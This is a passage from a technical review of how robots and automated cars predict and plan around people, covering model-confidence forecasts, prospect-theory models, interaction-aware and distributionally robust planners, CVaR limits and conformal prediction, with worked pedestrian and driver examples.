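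The same idea works for forecasts that don't explicitly represent the person's goals. The neural network in Nakamura and Bansal's planner gives its forecast as a bell curve, and the planner divides the variance by β, so low confidence widens the curve without changing the most likely movement.

### Tests with a drone and a ground robot

Fisac and colleagues tested model confidence in a planner for a small drone that flies around a walking person. The planner uses a chance constraint, which requires the probability of a bad event to stay below a limit. Here the event is a collision and the limit is 1%. The planner covers the drone's own deviations from its path with a worst-case bound, so the collision probability reflects only uncertainty about where the person will be.

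To save time, the planner treats the risk at a plan's riskiest moment as the risk of the whole plan. It accepts a plan with a 0.9% risk at each of five moments as if the total risk were 0.9%, although the total could be as high as 4.5%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it.

Sixteen people each walked three routes, which gave 48 recordings. The researchers replayed the recordings while a simulated drone flew to its goal in the same space, about 3.7 m square. The walkers could not react to the drone, and the planner assumed that they wouldn't. The researchers compared a drone that updated β with two that kept it fixed, one at 0.05 and one at 10.

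On the first route, people walked straight to a goal on the drones' list, and all three drones performed about equally well. On the second, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drones' map. The drone that updated β almost always kept a safe distance. It stayed farther from people than the other two and reached its goal sooner. On the third route, people visited two listed goals and then returned to the start, which was not on the list. The drones kept similar distances from people, but the one that updated β finished several seconds earlier.

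Unsurprisingly, the drone with β fixed at 10 flew too close to people who walked around the spill. The drone with β fixed at 0.05 also flew closer than the one that updated β, even though it had the widest forecast of the three. The chance constraint may be part of the reason. If the forecast were spread evenly over the whole space, the chance of the person being inside the 30 cm square that the drone has to avoid would be only 0.7%, before any allowance for the drone's own errors. That is below the limit, so the planner could send the drone almost anywhere. A chance constraint can therefore be easier to satisfy when the forecast is very uncertain about where the person is.

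The team also demonstrated this with a real drone flying around a person. They assume that people do not react to the drone, arguing that a small indoor drone should keep out of everyone's way and that people who do avoid it will only make a collision less likely. The second argument is weaker for a car, since a pedestrian may step out because the car has slowed down.

These forecasts were slow to compute, which had limited earlier demonstrations to slow robots and at most two people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full calculation with 8,192 random samples, processed in parallel on a graphics processor. For each sample, the method draws a goal and a value of β from the current belief, then simulates the person's steps. With ten goals, five values of β and 96 possible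 movements, a ten-step forecast for one person takes 8 milliseconds. The reported 300-fold speed-up is relative to a simple Python program on an ordinary processor. A compiled version of that program takes 229 milliseconds, about 29 times as long as the graphics processor.

They then tested the method on a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 m room, with up to five real people who walked to randomly assigned goals that the robot did not know. With five people, the system produced 11 forecasts per second and the robot averaged 0.7 m/s. With two people and a different planner, it produced 45 forecasts per second and the robot reached 1.1 m/s.

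The planner heavily penalized any position where the collision probability reached 10%, a much looser limit than the 1% in the drone study. Even so, the robot was too cautious at first, because the forecasts for several people filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues solved this by giving fast movements almost no probability for anyone the camera detected standing still. This may be reasonable in a room where people stop for a moment at each goal, but at a kerb the planner would nearly ignore the possibility that a pedestrian who is standing still starts to run.

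The researchers also saw near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and the people. People often changed course in response to the robot, although the model assumes they don't. The trials show that the method runs fast enough for a room with five people. They provide less evidence about safety, because the researchers don't report the number of near-misses and did not test another method of predicting people's movements in the same room for comparison.

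### When people's errors are predictable

Lowering β flattens the forecast but can't reverse its ranking of the actions. In the two-action example, the worse action never gets a probability above one half, however often the person chooses it. This is a problem if people make the same mistake most of the time.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, look at choices under risk, where psychologists have found such mistakes. Many people prefer a certain $100 to an 80% chance of $130, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. Cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics, explains this by changing both the rewards and the probabilities. A reward R counts as

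v(R) = R^α if R is a gain, and −λ(−R)^κ if it is a loss

The exponents α and κ lie between 0 and 1 and shrink the differences between large amounts. If λ is greater than 1, losses weigh more than gains of the same size. A probability p counts as

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with a separate exponent for losses. If γ is below 1, this gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. With γ = 0.6, for example, an 80% chance counts as about 60%. The gamble then seems to be worth $78 even if we leave the rewards unchanged, and the certain $100 looks better. Kwon and colleagues put the resulting values into the noisily rational formula in place of the ordinary expected rewards. People still choose noisily, but the action they are most likely to choose may be one that is worse on average.

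Their first study was an online survey that asked 30 people to imagine approaching a yellow light on their way to return a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket, and if they stopped, they would pay a fee for returning the car late. The researchers varied the chance of a red light (5% or 95%), how much participants knew about this chance, and whether they had eight seconds or unlimited time to answer.

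In every condition, most participants chose to stop, even when the chance of red was 5% and accelerating was better on average. When one option was clearly better, 93% of choices were correct, so the participants seem to have understood the task. The prospect-theory model matched the choices much more closely than the noisily rational model when the chance of red was 5%, but the two models did about equally well when it was 95%.

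This doesn't tell an automated car when it can turn left across the other driver's path. In a later version of the paper, Kwon and colleagues report that between 55% and 80% of respondents made the majority choice, depending on the condition. Even a perfect model of these drivers would predict that at least one in five accelerates, which is far too many for the car to turn in front of them. The error in the survey was also harmless, since a driver who stops unnecessarily only loses time. The dangerous error is to accelerate when the light will probably turn red, and Kwon and colleagues used simulated drivers to test their model on that error.

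In the second study, people and a robot arm stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. In an online survey of 50 people, 84% chose the stable tower. The closest the noisily rational model can get to this behaviour is to give each tower a probability of one half, and it scored about as badly as that forecast.

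Ten people then built towers with a real robot arm, once with each model. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. With the noisily rational model, the arm often reached for the cup the person wanted. With the prospect-theory model, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Kwon and colleagues take the shorter distance as a sign of safety, because the arm had to replan when it got in someone's way. The differences in time and distance were both statistically significant, but the sample was small, and six of the ten people had worked with the robot before.

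In both studies, the researchers appear to have scored the models on the same choices they fitted them to, which favours the prospect-theory model because it has more parameters. The later version of the paper includes a stricter test, in which 17 people each played two maze games. The researchers fitted the models to one maze and tested them on the other, and the prospect-theory model still predicted better. Twelve of the 17 took a 5% chance of 25 points over a certain 2 points, although the gamble was worth 1.25 on average. Elsewhere in the same maze, 15 of them took a safe path worth about 0.9 points over a risky one worth 1.1. No single value of β can describe a group that takes too much risk in one choice and too little in another.

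To use prospect theory, the robot has to know the rewards and probabilities the person faces. The experimenters set these in the surveys, but a car can only guess how much a late pedestrian wants to catch a bus. Prospect theory also describes deliberate choices, so it doesn't help predict what someone will do if they trip or haven't noticed the car.

### Planning on the other driver's response

The methods so far forecast the person's movement first and then plan around it. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, let the forecast depend on the plan. They first learn a reward function for human drivers through inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what people value from how they behave. For each plan u_R that the robot could carry out, the planner computes the driver's best response and then chooses the plan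 with the highest reward for the robot:

u_H*(u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

best plan = argmax over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

Here R_H and R_R are the driver's and the robot's rewards in state x. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of this work, describes it as a leader-follower game.

When changing lanes, a planner that treats the other driver as a moving obstacle merges behind them, whereas Sadigh and colleagues' planner merges in front because it predicts that the driver will brake. Their planner also blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that the other driver would go first. The optimization produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them. The user study suggests that they influence real people as intended.

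A car that expects people to yield may leave them no choice. Suppose that stepping in front of the moving car is worth 10 less to a pedestrian at the kerb than waiting. With β = 1, the noisily rational model gives stepping out a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so the car keeps its speed. The pedestrian waits to avoid being hit, and the planner exploits this to go first. The problem is hard to detect from observation because every pedestrian who jumps back and every driver who brakes hard to avoid a merging car behaves as the model predicted. The data will therefore seem to confirm that people are willing to yield.

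One reply is that cars influence each other whether or not their planners account for it. Human drivers also nudge into a lane and expect others to make room. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) say that a car that treats people as moving obstacles is physically safe but defensive and hard for others to read, and they found that a car that accounted for people's responses in its planning was more efficient. This is a good argument for modelling the response, but it doesn't justify giving the driver's inconvenience no weight. A designer could include the driver's reward in the robot's objective.

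The car can also check how someone responds before it relies on them. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues add a reward for learning about the driver:

reward = H(b before) − H(b after) + λ × (ordinary driving reward)

H is the entropy of the robot's belief about the driver, which is highest when the robot is most uncertain, and λ sets the weight of ordinary driving relative to H. Suppose the other driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, so the entropy is one bit. If both types would drive on as long as the robot stays in its lane, the robot learns nothing by waiting. If it nudges towards their lane, an attentive driver might brake with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.1. Whether or not the driver brakes, the robot can then assign 90% probability to one of the two types, and the entropy falls to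 0.47 bits.

In simulation and in a user study, this kind of probing worked significantly better than only watching. The later paper describes a car that inches forward at a junction to see whether it can go. But the car identifies a distracted driver by their failure to react, so inching forward is safe only if the car still has room to pull back.

Lo, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces*, build that requirement into the planner. Their robot predicts ordinary reactions for most of its plan and assumes the worst reaction only at the critical point where a collision could follow:

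best plan = argmax { expected reward before the critical point + worst-case value at it }

The planner discards a plan if it finds that a person could cause a collision by changing speed within a set limit. The researchers tested the planner on several pedestrian models based on a field study of people passing a robot. The robot had no collisions, even with pedestrians whose behaviour its model did not cover, and it avoided 55% of the unplanned stops that a baseline planner made. The researchers counted a collision only when the robot came within 0.8 m of a person at more than 0.3 m/s, reasoning that people easily avoid slower objects.

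This seems the best of the replies, because the robot can expect cooperation without depending on it. But it helps a car less than a slow indoor robot. At 50 km/h, the critical point for the pedestrian at the kerb is about 23 m away. If the planner has to assume at that point that the pedestrian may start crossing at any moment, the car must already have slowed to the 22 km/h that the worst-case calculation allowed.

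Model confidence can also limit how far the robot relies on people to yield. If β falls from 1 to 0.1, the probability that the pedestrian steps in front of the car rises from near zero to 0.27. The expected cost of keeping speed then exceeds the 0.2 cost of slowing down, so the car gives way.

### Low confidence compared with a larger radius

A lower β and a larger ambiguity radius both widen the forecast. A lower β spreads the extra probability evenly over all the actions the designer has listed, regardless of how they would affect the plan, while a larger radius lets the robust planner shift probability towards the actions that would be worst for the plan it is evaluating.

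Suppose the designer lists 12 actions for the pedestrian at the kerb, and only stepping out is dangerous. At β = 0, stepping out has a probability of 1/12, or 0.083. If the nominal probability was 0.1, giving the planner's model no weight has slightly lowered the estimated danger. With only four actions on the list, the probability would have been 0.25. The robust calculation does not depend on how finely the designer divides the harmless actions. With a radius of 0.25, it raises 0.1 to 0.25 for either list.

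The table shows the probability of stepping out for the list of 12 actions. The car slows down if it is above 0.2.

| Forecast | Nominal probability 0.1 | Nominal probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Radius of 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.017 |
| β = 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| β = 0, then a radius of 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

In the first column, the radius is enough to make the car slow down, and using low β alone would be a mistake. In the second, the model assigns a probability close to 1 to the pedestrian waiting. The radius barely helps in this case, because the chi-squared divergence allows only a small increase in the probability of a behaviour that is very rare under the nominal distribution. Low β gives stepping out a substantial probability, but not enough to change the plan. The car slows down only when the planner combines low β with the radius.

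The radius already applies when a pedestrian first comes into view, whereas β falls only after the pedestrian does something the model did not predict.

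## Planning for the worst plausible distribution of human behaviour

The radius protects the car as soon as a pedestrian appears, but a designer has to choose it. Sinha and colleagues tried six settings for racing and compared the results. The designer cannot use trial and error with people on the road, but can tie the radius to the amount of data, as in the first kerb example. The car then becomes less cautious as the evidence grows.

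Schuurmans and Patrinos (2021), in *A General Framework for Learning-Based Distributionally Robust MPC of Markov Jump Systems*, give formulas for such a radius. If people choose among d possible decisions and the designer has recorded m of them, the total variation distance between the recorded frequencies and the true distribution is at most

√((d ln 2 − ln α) / (2m))

with probability at least 1 − α. At the kerb there are two decisions, and the nominal probability of stepping out is 0.1. With α = 0.05, the worst-case probability is 0.25 after 100 pedestrians, 0.15 after 1,000 and 0.11 after 10,000. The car slows down until it has data on about 220 people.

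The chi-squared radius needed only about 35 observations, but that figure relied on an approximation for large samples. The formula from Schuurmans and Patrinos holds for any sample size but requires about six times as much data. Even then, the ambiguity set has a probability α of missing the true distribution. They point out that no ambiguity set can contain the true distribution with certainty unless it is so large that the data no longer matter.

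### What people decide and how they move

In *Safe Interactive Motion Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Optimal Control*, Börve, Murgovski and colleagues divide the uncertainty about a person into motion uncertainty, such as whether someone is walking at 1.0 or 1.1 m/s, and decision uncertainty, such as whether they will stop or go through the intersection.

Uncertainty about walking speed and uncertainty about the decision to cross call for different treatment. After two seconds, the difference between 1.0 and 1.1 m/s is 20 cm, and a slightly wider margin around the predicted position covers it. The decision to cross determines whether the pedestrian enters the lane at all. Suppose the lane runs from 2 m to 5 m in front of the pedestrian. When the car arrives, the pedestrian will either still be at the kerb or have walked 6 m and cleared the lane. A margin wide enough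 to include both positions covers the whole lane, although neither position is in it.

A planner can avoid this by listing the decisions the human might make and preparing a separate response to each. Its uncertainty is then about a few probabilities, which an ambiguity set can describe.

### A tree of decisions

Schuurmans and Patrinos model the other agent as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next decision depends only on the present one. For a driver on a highway, a decision might be the lane they want to be in. The planner counts how often each decision was followed by each possible next one, estimates the probabilities from these counts and puts an ambiguity set around the estimates. If it has no data on what follows a certain decision, it starts by treating every next decision as equally likely.

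The planner then builds a scenario tree. The root is the present situation, with one branch for each decision the person could make next. Each branch leads to a new situation, called a node, which branches again. The robot chooses one action for every node, so its plan contains a different response to each sequence of decisions. Schuurmans and Patrinos prefer this to a single fixed sequence of actions, which would have to suit every possible future and would become too cautious as uncertainty accumulated.

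To find the robust cost of a plan, the planner works backwards from the ends of the tree:

V(node) = cost at the node + max over q in the ambiguity set of Σ qⱼ V(branch j)

Suppose the pedestrian has two chances to step out before the car passes. Each has a nominal probability of 0.1, but the radius of the ambiguity set allows it to be as high as 0.25. Keeping speed costs 1 if the pedestrian steps out either time, and slowing down at once costs 0.2. If the pedestrian waits the first time, the robust cost of keeping speed for the rest of the journey is 0.25. The robust cost from the start is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.44, compared with 0.19 under the nominal probabilities. An ordinary expected-cost planner keeps its speed, while the robust planner slows down.

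The calculation picks a new worst distribution at every node, so the caution compounds. With six chances to step out, the nominal cost of keeping speed is 0.47 and the robust cost is 0.82. The tree also grows quickly. With two possible decisions at each of six steps, it has 64 possible endings. Allowing three decisions at each step raises that to 729, and keeping two decisions but using twelve shorter steps raises it to 4,096.

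The first applications were to driving. *Learning-Based Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control for Adaptive Cruise Control* (2020) plans for a car that follows a human driver, and includes a condition that ensures the planner can always find another acceptable plan at the next step. *Safe, Learning-Based MPC for Highway Driving under Lane-Change Uncertainty* (2022) applies the method to drivers who may change lanes. In simulation, the car observes the other vehicle, updates its estimate of how often the driver changes lanes, and gradually becomes less cautious without relying too much on a small sample.

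This kind of learning suits a driver who stays in view and makes the same choice repeatedly. Schuurmans and Patrinos assume that every decision keeps recurring, which guarantees that the planner eventually learns all the probabilities. For a pedestrian at the kerb, the car has to rely on data about other pedestrians, so a small radius means only that the car's estimate of the average pedestrian's behaviour is good.

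### Conditional value-at-risk

A planner that minimizes expected cost may accept a high probability of a collision if the alternative is slow enough. Schuurmans and Patrinos therefore add a limit on risk. They use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in the worst share ε of outcomes:

CVaR(L) = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / ε }

For collision avoidance, L can be the distance by which the person comes inside the robot's safety margin, with a negative value if they stay outside it. Suppose ε is 10% and a plan keeps the person 2 m outside the margin with probability 0.95 but lets them come 1 m inside it with probability 0.05. The worst 10% of outcomes is split equally between these two cases, so the CVaR is (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 m. If the person came 3 m inside the margin instead of 1 m, the CVaR would be +0.5 m.

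The planner accepts a plan only if its CVaR is zero or less. This also enforces the chance constraint. If the person came inside the margin with a probability of more than 10%, the worst 10% of outcomes would all have a positive loss, so their average would be positive too. CVaR is stricter than the chance constraint because it also accounts for how severe a violation is. Both plans in the example keep the probability at 5%, but the planner rejects the second. CVaR is also much easier to handle in an optimization.

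In the robust version, the highest CVaR under any distribution in the ambiguity set has to be zero or less. Schuurmans and Patrinos also allow for the possibility that the set has missed the true distribution. To keep the overall probability of a violation below ε, the planner has to work with a stricter limit of

(ε − α) / (1 − α)

If the overall limit on the probability of a violation is 10% and the ambiguity set misses the true distribution with probability 5%, the planner may accept a violation probability of only about 5.3% when the set contains the true distribution. If the set misses it with probability 10%, the planner has to avoid a violation under every listed decision that the set allows. An ambiguity set therefore has to contain the true distribution with a higher probability than the safety level it is supposed to guarantee.

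### Decisions that depend on the car

Probabilities estimated by counting how often one decision follows another depend only on what the pedestrian did before, so they cannot capture a pedestrian who steps out because the car slowed down. Börve (2026), in *Towards Safe and Efficient, Interactive Planning with Learning-based Optimal Control*, finds a similar flaw in the common design with separate prediction and planning modules.

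*Interaction-aware Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving* (2022) models surrounding drivers with probabilities that depend on the traffic situation, and uses this model to plan lane changes. *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (Börve, Murgovski and colleagues, 2026) adds an ambiguity set to a model of this kind. The probability of each decision the person might make depends on the positions and speeds of both the robot and the person. At every node of the tree, the planner calculates where both would be under its plan and recomputes the probabilities. If the robot brakes in one branch, the person becomes more or less likely to go first in all the branches that follow.

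The planner learns these probabilities from n recorded situations and the decisions people made in them. Börve and colleagues then derive the radius in three steps.

1. Learning theory limits how much worse the learned model predicts than the true one. With probability at least 1 − α, the difference is no more than a bound r, which shrinks as n grows.

2. With the measure of prediction error they use, this difference equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and the learned distribution, averaged over all situations. For one situation, the divergence is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/p̂ᵢ), where p is the true distribution and p̂ the learned one.

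3. The planner needs a radius for the situation it is in, and a small average can hide a large error in a few situations. If the average is at most r, the divergence can reach a value η in at most a share r/η of situations. Börve and colleagues use η as the radius, and the set contains the true distribution with probability at least (1 − r/η)(1 − α).

The guarantee covers errors from having too little data. It assumes that the true probabilities have the mathematical form that the planner fits. In the test, the inputs are the times that each car needs to reach the crossing. If a real driver's decision also depended on whether they had seen the other car, more recordings of the same inputs would not correct the model. The share in the third step also refers to the mix of situations in the data, and the robot can change that mix by driving differently.

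For safety, the planner adds up the collision probabilities at all the nodes under the worst distributions and keeps the total below a limit. Fisac and colleagues' drone planner used only the probability at the riskiest moment, which could understate the risk of the whole plan. The sum can't understate that risk, but it can overstate it, for example by counting one long collision several times.

### The road-crossing simulation

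Börve and colleagues tested the planner on two cars that approach a crossing on different roads. Both start 15 m away at 20 km/h. One is automated, and the other follows a standard driver model and either brakes hard or continues smoothly at each step. The automated car plans six steps of one second each and must keep the total probability of coming within 3 m of the other car below 10%.

They compared their planner with two others. Robust MPC ignores the probabilities and avoids a violation at every node of the tree. Stochastic MPC is given the true probabilities, which no real car could have. Every simulated run ends with the automated car crossing first, the other car crossing first, or a violation of the 3 m distance.

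| Planner | Expected cost | Automated car crosses first | Other car crosses first | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust MPC | 188.55 | 1.71% | 98.29% | 0.00% |
| Distributionally robust, 10³ samples | 45.32 | 50.00% | about 50% | about 0% |
| Distributionally robust, 10⁶ samples | 30.50 | 50.31% | 49.57% | 0.12% |
| Distributionally robust, 10⁹ samples | 24.36 | 55.90% | 42.88% | 1.22% |
| Stochastic MPC, true probabilities | 18.85 | 58.76% | 38.32% | 2.92% |

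As the number of samples grows, the distributionally robust planner's result moves from that of robust MPC towards that of a planner with perfect knowledge. The first thousand samples remove 84% of the difference in cost between those two, with almost no violations. Börve and colleagues suggest that robust MPC performs worse because of a few very unlikely scenarios, and their formulas support this. At the start, when both cars are 2.7 seconds from the crossing, one of the other driver's two decisions has a true probability of about 1 in 11 million, but robust MPC still has to plan for it.

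More data made the car less safe in this test, raising violations from about zero to 1.22%, because the planner used the extra information to take more of the risk that the 10% limit allowed. This is how the method should work, but a designer who wanted the extra data to reduce collisions would also have to lower the limit.

The results are little evidence of how real people would respond, since the other driver was a program and the planner was given both of its possible manoeuvres exactly. The planner had to estimate only how likely each was, using a model of the correct form. The automated car also followed its tree for six seconds without replanning. One-second steps are long for this task. At 20 km/h, each car travels 5.6 m between two nodes, so if the roads meet at a right angle, the cars could in principle collide between two checks even if they are more than 3 m apart at both.

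### How much the guarantee covers

The formula for the bound in this test is

r = (BR / √n) × (2 + √(2 ln(2/α)))

B limits the size of the inputs, and R limits the size of the model's parameters. Börve and colleagues set both to √18, so BR = 18, and they choose √r as the radius. They do not report α or the resulting coverage. The values in the table are calculated from their formulas with α = 0.1.

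| Samples | Bound r | Radius √r | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 2.53 | Not defined | None |
| 10⁶ | 0.080 | 0.28 | 64.5% |
| 10⁹ | 0.0025 | 0.050 | 85.5% |

The radius is defined only if r is at most 1. With a thousand samples, r is well above 1, and changing α would not bring it below 1.8. The largest improvement in the simulation therefore came at a sample size where the theory gives no guarantee. With α = 0.1, the guarantee starts at about 6,400 samples.

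With a million samples, the set could miss the true distribution in more than a third of cases. The best choice of α raises the coverage to about 69% for a million samples and 94% for a billion. By the rule from Schuurmans and Patrinos, certifying a 10% limit requires more than 90% coverage, even for a single decision. Only the planner with a billion samples could reach that coverage, and it would have to lower its own limit from 10% to about 4%. A fleet that recorded a million crossings a day would need almost three years to collect a billion samples.

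These sets are also large. At the kerb, a radius of 0.28 raises the probability of stepping out from 0.1 to 0.38. After a billion samples it is still 0.21, so the car would slow down. The relative increase is even larger for unlikely decisions. With the radius for a million samples, the decision with a true probability of 1 in 11 million can be assigned a probability of up to 2.5%, which helps to explain why the simulated car remained so cautious.

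Börve and colleagues suspect that their bounds are too conservative, and they leave to future work a proof that the planner satisfies its safety constraint. The simulation showed low violation rates with that driver model, but these rates do not come from the guarantee.

### A pedestrian who turns back halfway

Setting the radius from data does not determine which distributions belong in the set. The pedestrian in the earlier example either waits at the kerb, with probability 0.9, or crosses and is 6 m away when the car arrives. A third possibility is that they start to cross, turn back, and are 3 m from the kerb, in the middle of the lane, when the car arrives. If none of the 1,000 pedestrians in the data did this, its nominal probability is zero.

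The table shows the highest probability of turning back that each kind of set allows, calculated at 95% confidence. The calculations use the radius formulas from Schuurmans and Patrinos where the radius matters.

| Ambiguity set | Highest probability of turning back |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared divergence, as in FormulaZero | 0 |
| KL divergence, as used by Börve and colleagues | 0 |
| KL divergence with the two distributions exchanged | 0.02 |
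| Total variation distance | 0.05 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.10 |
| Fixed mean and variance | 0.36 |

With the KL divergence in the second row, as with the chi-squared divergence, the planner cannot give any weight to a listed behaviour that nobody has shown yet. Exchanging the two distributions in the KL divergence allows the planner to do so, as the total variation distance does. Schuurmans and Patrinos use this version.

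These two measures differ in how quickly evidence reduces that weight. For the worst-case probability of turning back to fall to one in a million, the planner would need about 57 million observations with the exchanged KL divergence and 2.5 trillion with the total variation distance. For rare and dangerous behaviour, the choice of measure can matter far more than the confidence level.

The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. *Learn-To-Propagate* (Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues, 2026) defines it through the most efficient way to move probability from one distribution to the other. In its simplest form, it is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it travels. Moving a probability of 0.1 from the kerb to the middle of the lane, 3 m away, gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 × 3 m = 0.3 m, which is roughly the radius for 1,000 pedestrians.

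A Wasserstein set can also cover positions instead of listed behaviours. The planner can then move probability to any point, and the smallest shift that puts the pedestrian in the lane moves them just across its edge. With the same radius, the probability that they are in the lane reaches 0.2. Nobody needs to have anticipated that the pedestrian might turn back, which is an advantage when the other agent is a person.

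Hakobyan and Yang (2020), in *Learning-Based Distributionally Robust Motion Control with Gaussian Processes*, use a set of this kind around a learned forecast of a moving obstacle. They limit the CVaR of how far the robot enters the space the obstacle occupies. In their example of a failed forecast, the obstacle abruptly changes its heading, like the pedestrian who turns back. In simulated racing, the robust planner stayed safe despite moderate forecast errors, but the ordinary version did not.

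The weakness of the Wasserstein distance is that someone has to define how far apart two behaviours are. This is easy for positions on a road, but there is no obvious distance between wanting to overtake and wanting to turn off. The sets also tend to grow as the planner looks further ahead. Figueiredo and colleagues carry these sets through a model of the robot's motion, where small differences can increase at every step, and collect new samples along the way to limit the radius.

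A moment-based set contains every distribution with a given mean and variance. At the kerb, the mean position is 0.6 m and the standard deviation is 1.8 m. One distribution with these values puts the pedestrian in the middle of the lane with probability 0.36 and 75 cm behind the kerb the rest of the time. It looks nothing like the data, but the set includes it. That probability would still be 0.36 after a million pedestrians, because more data make the estimated mean and variance more accurate but do not shrink the set.

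The same set leaves out a much more plausible error. If a quarter of pedestrians cross, the mean position is 1.5 m, so the true distribution lies outside the set. The robust planner in the first kerb example was built to handle this error.

### Robots in recorded crowds

Moment-based sets have a practical advantage because the planner needs only a mean and a covariance, which describes the spread in two dimensions. In *Integrating Predictive Motion Uncertainties with Distributionally Robust Risk-Aware Control*, Ryu and Mehr (2024) chose them for DRCC-MPC, their planner for a robot that moves through crowds. They argue that the right radius for other sets depends on the problem and is hard to know in advance.

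A neural network forecasts where each pedestrian will go. The planner draws 30 possible paths from this forecast and computes the mean and covariance of the person's position at each moment. It then requires the worst-case CVaR to be zero or less for every pedestrian at every step. In one dimension, with standard deviation σ, this reduces to a simple rule for the distance from the predicted mean position:

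distance ≥ σ / √ε

For ε = 0.1, the robot has to stay 3.2 standard deviations from the mean position. If the planner assumed a normal distribution, 1.6 would be enough, so making no assumption about the distribution's shape roughly doubles the distance. This works reasonably well for motion uncertainty. But for the pedestrian who either waits or crosses, the robot would have to stay 5.7 m from the mean position, where the pedestrian will never be.

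To find a plan, the robot samples 400 sequences of movements, keeps the best 40, samples new ones similar to them and repeats this for five rounds. If no sequence satisfies the constraint, it continues with the least risky ones. This keeps the robot moving, but the collision limit then no longer holds.

Ryu and Mehr tested the planner in simulation on recordings of real pedestrians at two places. The Hotel recording has eight people in ten seconds and the ETH recording has 16. They ran 300 trials on each and counted a collision when the robot came within 40 cm of a person. The table compares three settings of DRCC-MPC with RSSAC, the best of the earlier planners, which minimizes average cost and includes a penalty for being close to people. The positional cost adds up the squared distance to the goal over time, so a lower value means faster progress.

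| Planner | Trials without collision (Hotel / ETH) | Mean closest distance (Hotel / ETH) | Positional cost (Hotel / ETH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCC-MPC, ε = 0.05 | 100% / 99.66% | 0.72 m / 0.87 m | 240 / 285 |
| DRCC-MPC, ε = 0.10 | 98.97% / 100% | 0.57 m / 0.69 m | 199 / 224 |
| DRCC-MPC, ε = 0.15 | 99.32% / 99.33% | 0.53 m / 0.69 m | 185 / 202 |
| RSSAC | 99.32% / 99.33% | 0.95 m / 1.09 m | 196 / 170 |

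Ryu and Mehr conclude that DRCC-MPC is safer than the earlier planners, but the evidence is thin. With about 300 trials per recording, one collision changes the result by a third of a percentage point, so the four rows differ by only a few collisions. RSSAC also kept more distance from people in both places, which Ryu and Mehr attribute to a margin in its collision penalty, and made faster progress on the ETH recording than DRCC-MPC did at any setting.

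The results show more clearly how the limit, ε, affects the robot. On the Hotel recording, lowering ε from 0.15 to 0.05 increased the closest distance by about a third and the cost by about 30%. On the ETH recording, the increases were about a quarter and 40%. A designer can therefore use ε to trade speed against distance. Ryu and Mehr also value ε as an easily interpreted measure of risk, but it is only a loose upper bound. The robot collided in at most about 1% of trials, although the limit allowed 5% to 15% per person at every step, and lowering the limit did not consistently reduce collisions.

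The recorded pedestrians could not react to the robot. One of the other planners assumes that people and robots share the work of avoiding collisions, and it completed only 48% of the Hotel trials and 31% of the ETH trials. Pedestrians able to react would probably have stepped aside more often, but they might also have stopped, hesitated or walked towards the robot. Ryu and Mehr leave such reactions to future work.

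*DRO-EDL-MPC* (Ham and Ahn, 2026), a later planner for automated driving, uses a forecasting network that estimates the uncertainty in both the mean and the variance of its forecast. The planner derives a robust CVaR constraint from this estimate and a chosen confidence level, with part of the calculation done in advance so that the car can plan quickly. An uncertain forecast can enlarge the set straight away, which addresses the main weakness of a set with a fixed mean. For a pedestrian who turns back halfway, this helps only if the network's estimated uncertainty is high before they turn.

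## Calibrating predictions when the person reacts to the robot

A planner can account for prediction errors without relying on the network's own estimate of its uncertainty. It can compare the network's past forecasts with what people then did, and stay far enough from the next forecast to allow for errors of that size. Conformal prediction uses those errors to compute a region that is guaranteed to contain the next outcome with a chosen probability.

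The main attraction of conformal prediction is that the designer needs to know little about people. It requires no list of goals or decisions. It works with any forecaster and any distribution of errors, and it can start with a few dozen recordings, far fewer than Börve and colleagues needed for their guarantee. A poor forecaster makes the region larger, but the guarantee still holds.

### From past errors to a safety radius

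Split conformal prediction keeps some recordings out of the forecaster's training and uses them only to measure its errors. Suppose a designer has 99 of these recordings, all of pedestrians at the kerb. For each one, the forecaster predicts the pedestrian's path over the next few seconds, and the designer notes the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment. For a failure rate of 10%, the designer sets the safety radius to the 90th smallest of these errors. This radius is a distance in metres, unlike the radius of an ambiguity set. If it is 0.8 m, the car stays 0.8 m farther from every predicted position than it would if it knew the pedestrian's path exactly.

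Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, give a short proof that this works. If the next pedestrian is like the 99 in the recordings, their error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among all the errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99. With N past errors and a failure rate of α, the safety radius is the kth smallest error, where

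k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

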